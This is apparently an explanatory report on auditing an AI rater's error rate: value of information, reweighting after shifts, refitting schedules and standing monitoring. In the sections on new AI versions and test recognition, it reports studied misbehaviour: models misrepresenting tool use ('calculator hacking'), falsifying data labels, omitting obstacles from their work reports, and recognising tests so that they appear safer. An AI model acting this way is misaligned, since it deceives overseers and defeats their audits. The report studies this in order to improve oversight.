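Suppose the overseer can audit 20 more cases at $10 each. Allowing for uncertainty about the true error rate, there is a 23% chance that none of the 20 is wrong. The combined error rate would then be 2 in 40, or 5%, and accepting the verdicts would save an expected $1,000 a month. There is a 25% chance of one error, which would make the rate 7.5% and the expected saving $500. With two errors the overseer would still have no preference, and with more the overseer would review the verdicts, so the audit would save nothing in either case. The audit costs $200 and is worth about $355 for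 one month's decision (0.23 × $1,000 + 0.25 × $500).

| Extra audited verdicts | Cost | Value for one month | Net value for one month | Net value for twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $281 | $181 | $3,269 |
| 20 | $200 | $355 | $155 | $4,066 |
| 60 | $600 | $443 | −$157 | $4,716 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $468 | −$532 | $4,615 |

Perfect information would be worth $513 a month. If the decision applies for only one month, the overseer should audit fewer than ten more verdicts. If it applies for a year and the error rate stays the same, 60 or 70 would be about right. The best number of audits depends heavily on how often the overseer will use the answer, which significance tests don't take into account.

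The value of a new audit also depends on earlier results. If ten of the first 20 tax verdicts had been wrong, the combined error rate would be 25% even if the next 20 were all correct. The overseer would review the category whatever the new audit found, so the audit would be worth nothing.

### Acting on the best estimate or waiting for proof

Sadatsafavi and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should adopt whichever course has the highest expected benefit, however uncertain it is, and that uncertainty should only affect whether to collect more data. For example, in an earlier paper on the same heart attack trial, *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022), Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues found that the 95% interval for the model's advantage over treating everyone included zero, but that the model had a 76% chance of being the better choice.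 Someone who insisted on statistical significance would have continued to treat everyone, even though that was probably the worse choice.

Waiting can also cost an overseer money. At the earlier prices, routing the rater's low-confidence verdicts saves about $3,200 a month if 30% of them are wrong, and loses about the same amount if only 20% are. Because the possible gain and loss are so similar, it makes little sense to demand far stronger evidence for routing than for waiting.

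The argument depends on an unbiased estimate, though, and if someone picked the rule from several, that estimate requires cases that weren't used to pick it. The people who propose a rule may also gain from its adoption while others bear the losses. Singh's reporting standard suits that situation because it requires anyone who claims that a compressed model is as good as the original to state a margin, meet it and release the results for each question.

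Sadatsafavi and colleagues also limit their principle to options that cost about the same to put in place. Some changes are hard to reverse, and some cut off further evidence. An overseer who sends too many verdicts to review will soon see reviewers confirming most of them, but one who wrongly stops reviewing a group may never hear about its errors. Stopping review therefore deserves a stricter standard, such as ruling out a loss beyond the tolerable limit.

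The overseer needs about 105 of the rater's low-confidence verdicts to show that the routing rule makes them more accurate. The second reviewer would check them all for $210, and auditors would settle the 30 or so disagreements for about $300. That is cheap enough to require before adopting the rule. Showing that the rule pays for itself is much harder, because it raises accuracy by 14 points and needs 10 to break even, a margin of only four. That test would take about 1,280 low-confidence verdicts and $3,600 of audits, which is more than the rule saves in a month, so on that question the overseer would do better to act on the best estimate.

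## Auditing again when something changes

Every correction, threshold and routing rule so far depends on new cases resembling the audited ones. When that stops being true, even a very large old audit can mislead, and the conformal guarantees fail because old and new cases are no longer exchangeable. But a change usually invalidates only part of what the overseer has learned, and replacing that part takes less work than starting again.

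### A new mix of cases

Suppose that next month 8,000 of the rater's 20,000 verdicts are in the low-confidence group, up from 4,000. The rater is still wrong on 30% of that group and 5% of the other, but its overall error rate rises from 10% to 15%. The overseer can detect a change without an audit, because the average stated confidence falls from 95% to 92%. But the earlier correction, which subtracts five points, would give an accuracy of 87%, when the true figure is 85%.

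Reweighting the old audit corrects this. If the overseer audited 100 verdicts from each group and found 30 errors in the low-confidence group and 5 in the high-confidence group, each audited low-confidence verdict now represents 80 verdicts and each audited high-confidence verdict represents 120. The estimated number of errors is 30 × 80 + 5 × 120 = 3,000, which is correct. The standard error rises only from 2.0 to 2.3 percentage points.

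Suppose the two groups keep their old sizes but the error rate in the high-confidence group rises from 5% to 11.25%. The overall error rate is again 15%, but the average stated confidence is still 95% and reweighting still gives an estimate of 10%. Only new audits can reveal this change. Reweighting also can't help with cases the old audit didn't cover, such as the first answers in a new language.

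*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an outdated mix of conversations matters. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had a new model write the next response, and used the results to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average with recent conversations and 2.44 with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, so the old cases were worse but still useful. The recent conversations came from a long period, and the researchers later concluded that using only the newest ones might have been better.

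### A new version of the AI

When the developer replaces the rater, the old error rates no longer apply, but the human labels are still valid because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the rater. The overseer can have the new rater judge the answers already audited and compare its verdicts with the labels, which takes no human time.

Like the paired tests described earlier, this comparison is more sensitive than two separate audits. Suppose that on 200 old answers, the new version makes 14 mistakes that the old one didn't and avoids 4 that the old one made. The error rate has risen by 5 points, with a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 3.3 for separate audits of 200 answers each. The method doesn't work for an AI that writes answers, since a new version will write different ones and people will have to label them.

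The overseer should run the new version with the same software and settings as in real use. Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on a behaviour they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of their largest errors, including this one, seem to have come from differences between the test software and the real product.

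Calculator hacking also shows why an overseer can't simply reuse an error model for a new version of an AI system. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, so audits of the previous version would have included no examples of it to fit the error model to.

Even a familiar error can become far more or less common. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the evaluation company Apollo Research gave two models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data labels. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. An error model based on Sol would have predicted 3,600 falsified runs for Astra.

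A similar overall score can hide a change in the kind of error. The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes two models that performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An overseer who relied on such reports would need to check more of them, even though the overall results were similar.

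Auditing again only when the version number changes isn't enough either. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the developer's standing instructions may explain some of that variation, but an overseer outside the company might not hear about them.

### New or more practised reviewers

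Changing the reviewer doesn't change the AI's error rate, but it can remove most of the benefit of a routing rule. Suppose the rater's second reviewer, who corrects 70% of wrong verdicts and spoils 10% of right ones, is replaced by one who corrects 50% and spoils 20%. In the low-confidence group of 4,000 verdicts, the new reviewer would correct 600 and spoil 560, so accuracy would rise by one percentage point instead of 14.

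The overseer would probably not notice the difference between the two reviewers, because the first overturns 1,120 of the 4,000 verdicts and the replacement overturns 1,160. To tell them apart, the overseer can slip old cases with known answers into the new reviewer's ordinary work. Using fifty wrong verdicts and fifty right ones would estimate the reviewer's overturn rate on each group with a standard error of 6 or 7 percentage points.

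Reviewers also change with practice. Jain and colleagues ran a later round of their fact-checking study with the same pool of people. Individuals' accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, though some of that could come from weaker raters dropping out. Search results and quotations from the AI, which had helped before, no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now significantly reduced accuracy, probably because people who are more accurate on their own have more to lose by following an AI that is often wrong. An overseer who tests a form of assistance on new reviewers should therefore test it again once they have experience.

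If the human auditors change, the measured error rate can change even when the AI hasn't, because the new auditors make different mistakes. Having the new auditors relabel some old cases, without seeing the earlier labels, would show whether they judge cases differently.

### An AI that recognises a test

Some overseers audit an AI on specially written test cases instead of its ordinary work. If the AI behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will be too favourable.

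Conventional tests are easy for an AI system to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT traffic. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question.

A model may recognise a test when asked without acting on it, but in tests designed to reveal misbehaviour, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real use. When it continued real conversations in a simulation, all three of the study's measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their real-world rates. Rerunning old cases from real use therefore seems much safer than writing new ones.

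Newer models show more of this awareness. At the same reasoning effort, Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The same limit applies to the 17 falsified runs in 10,000. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz argues that similar test scores from one model to the next should worry us because the tests are becoming more misleading.

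None of this evidence concerns how accurately an AI marks answers, so the effect on a rater's error rate could be small. But the overseer can avoid the problem without extra work by drawing the audit sample at random from real verdicts after the rater has given them, when it is too late for the rater to treat those cases differently. If the overseer also uses written test cases, and the rater's error rate is clearly lower on them than on real cases of similar difficulty, the AI may be recognising the test cases.

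### How much to refit, and how often

After new audits, the overseer has to decide how much of the error model to change. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, studied this decision using a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted the original model to 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died. Over the next six years the death rate averaged 13.2%, so the old model's predictions became too high.

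They divided the 10,948 later patients into 24 quarters, averaging 456 patients and 60 deaths each. After every quarter, they updated the model by one of several strategies and tested it on the next quarter's patients. The strategies included the recalibration methods and the closed testing procedure described earlier. The table shows the Brier score (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, so lower is better) and the calibration slope, which is ideally 1.

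| Strategy | Numbers fitted | Brier score, latest quarter only | Slope, latest quarter only | Brier score, latest eight quarters | Slope, latest eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Shift | 1 | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.113 | 0.80 |
| Shift and stretch | 2 | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.113 | 0.92 |
| Closed testing | varies | 0.116 | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.64 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.02 | 0.113 | 0.76 |

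The full refit on a single quarter's data gave no statistically significant improvement over never updating, and its slope was close to zero. Schnellinger and colleagues' conclusion that every strategy beat never updating is therefore too favorable to that refit. The refit needed about eight times as much data to match the Brier score of a simple shift.

The k/(2D) rule explains most of this. If the old model had continued to predict a 17.8% risk when the true rate was 13.2%, a shift would break even at about 64 patients. Refitting 15 numbers would take about 960 patients to break even if it improved the predictions no more than the shift did. One quarter's 456 patients were more than enough for the shift but too few for the refit. On the Brier score, however, two quarters were enough for the refit to beat the old model. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a large rise in creatinine,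 a sign of kidney trouble, so those quarters' data contained no information about that factor's weight.

When the researchers waited to collect more data, applying the shift every two years instead of every quarter, a standard measure of miscalibration rose from 29 to 70. For the rater, this suggests making small corrections often and refitting the whole error model rarely. A shift had an advantage here because the main change was in the overall death rate. It would do less well if a new version of the rater improved on some topics and got worse on others.

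### Discounting old cases

The overseer can keep the old cases but give them less weight than new ones. Bayesian updating starts from what the old cases showed and revises it with the new ones. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which a "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1 controls how much the old evidence counts. The method divides the variance of the old estimate by this factor, so a factor of 0.5 doubles the variance. For a simple error rate, this has the same effect as counting each old case as half a case.

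Suppose last month's audit found 20 errors in 200 verdicts and this month's found 15 in 100. With a factor of 0.5, the old audit counts as 10 errors in 100, so the combined estimate is 25/200, or 12.5%. The table compares this method with the alternatives. Its last two columns give each method's typical error if the true rate has stayed at 10% and if it has risen to 15%.

| Treatment of last month's audit | Estimate | Typical error, rate still 10% | Typical error, rate now 15% |
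|---|---|---|---|
| Count in full | 11.7% | 1.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Count at half | 12.5% | 1.8 points | 3.3 points |
| Discard | 15.0% | 3.0 points | 3.6 points |

Giving the old cases half weight adds almost no error if the rate hasn't changed, and gives the smallest error of the three if it has. The discount compounds each month, so with a factor of 0.5, an audit from three months ago counts as one-eighth of a case. An overseer who audits 100 verdicts a month will then never have evidence worth more than 200 cases. With a factor of 0.8, the limit is 500.

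Tanner and colleagues compared Bayesian updating with recalibration and refitting in simulations inspired by the Covid-19 pandemic, when death rates changed and vaccines arrived. In the simulations where death rates changed, every method improved calibration compared with not updating, and updating repeatedly worked better than updating once. Bayesian updating performed well overall, even when a new treatment appeared and the data included few deaths. On real British health records, where deaths were rare, no method was consistently best.

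A constant discount suits gradual change, but after the developer replaces the model, I would give the old error rates little or no weight and rely on rerunning the old answers.

### A standing audit

To notice a change in the error rate, the overseer needs a regular sample. The simplest plan is to audit the same number of randomly drawn verdicts every month and raise an alarm if the errors reach a fixed number. The table gives this number for a rater that is normally wrong 10% of the time, with a false alarm about once in 100 months. It then shows how quickly the plan would detect a rise to 15%. (These calculations are original.)

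| Verdicts audited each month | Errors that raise an alarm | Chance of detection each month | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 12% | 8.3 months |
| 100 | 18 | 24% | 4.2 months |
| 200 | 31 | 45% | 2.2 months |
| 400 | 55 | 78% | 1.3 months |

Treating each month separately wastes information, because three slightly bad months in a row are stronger evidence than one. A running total, which statisticians call a CUSUM, combines the evidence from successive months. With 100 verdicts a month, the overseer adds each month's errors to the total and subtracts 12, a number between the 10 errors expected normally and the 15 expected after the rise. The overseer resets the total to zero if it falls below zero and raises the alarm if it reaches 8. Three months with 15 errors each would bring the total to 9 and raise an alarm, although no single month reaches 18. This rule also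 gives a false alarm about once in 100 months, but it detects the rise after 3.3 months on average instead of 4.2.

An undetected rise to 15% adds 1,000 wrong verdicts a month, which costs $20,000 at the earlier price of $20 an error. Under the simple rule, auditing 200 verdicts a month instead of 100 costs another $1,000 a month and detects the rise two months sooner. If the overseer could remove the extra errors as soon as the rise was detected, the earlier detection would save about $40,000 each time, so the larger audit would pay for itself if such a rise happened more than once every 40 months.

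Neither plan detects a rise in errors well when it is confined to a small category. If the rater's error rate on tax questions, which are 5% of its work, rose from 10% to 50%, its overall error rate would rise only to 12%. The simple rule with 100 verdicts would then have about a 5% chance of raising an alarm each month. An overseer who is particularly worried about tax questions needs a separate monthly sample of them.
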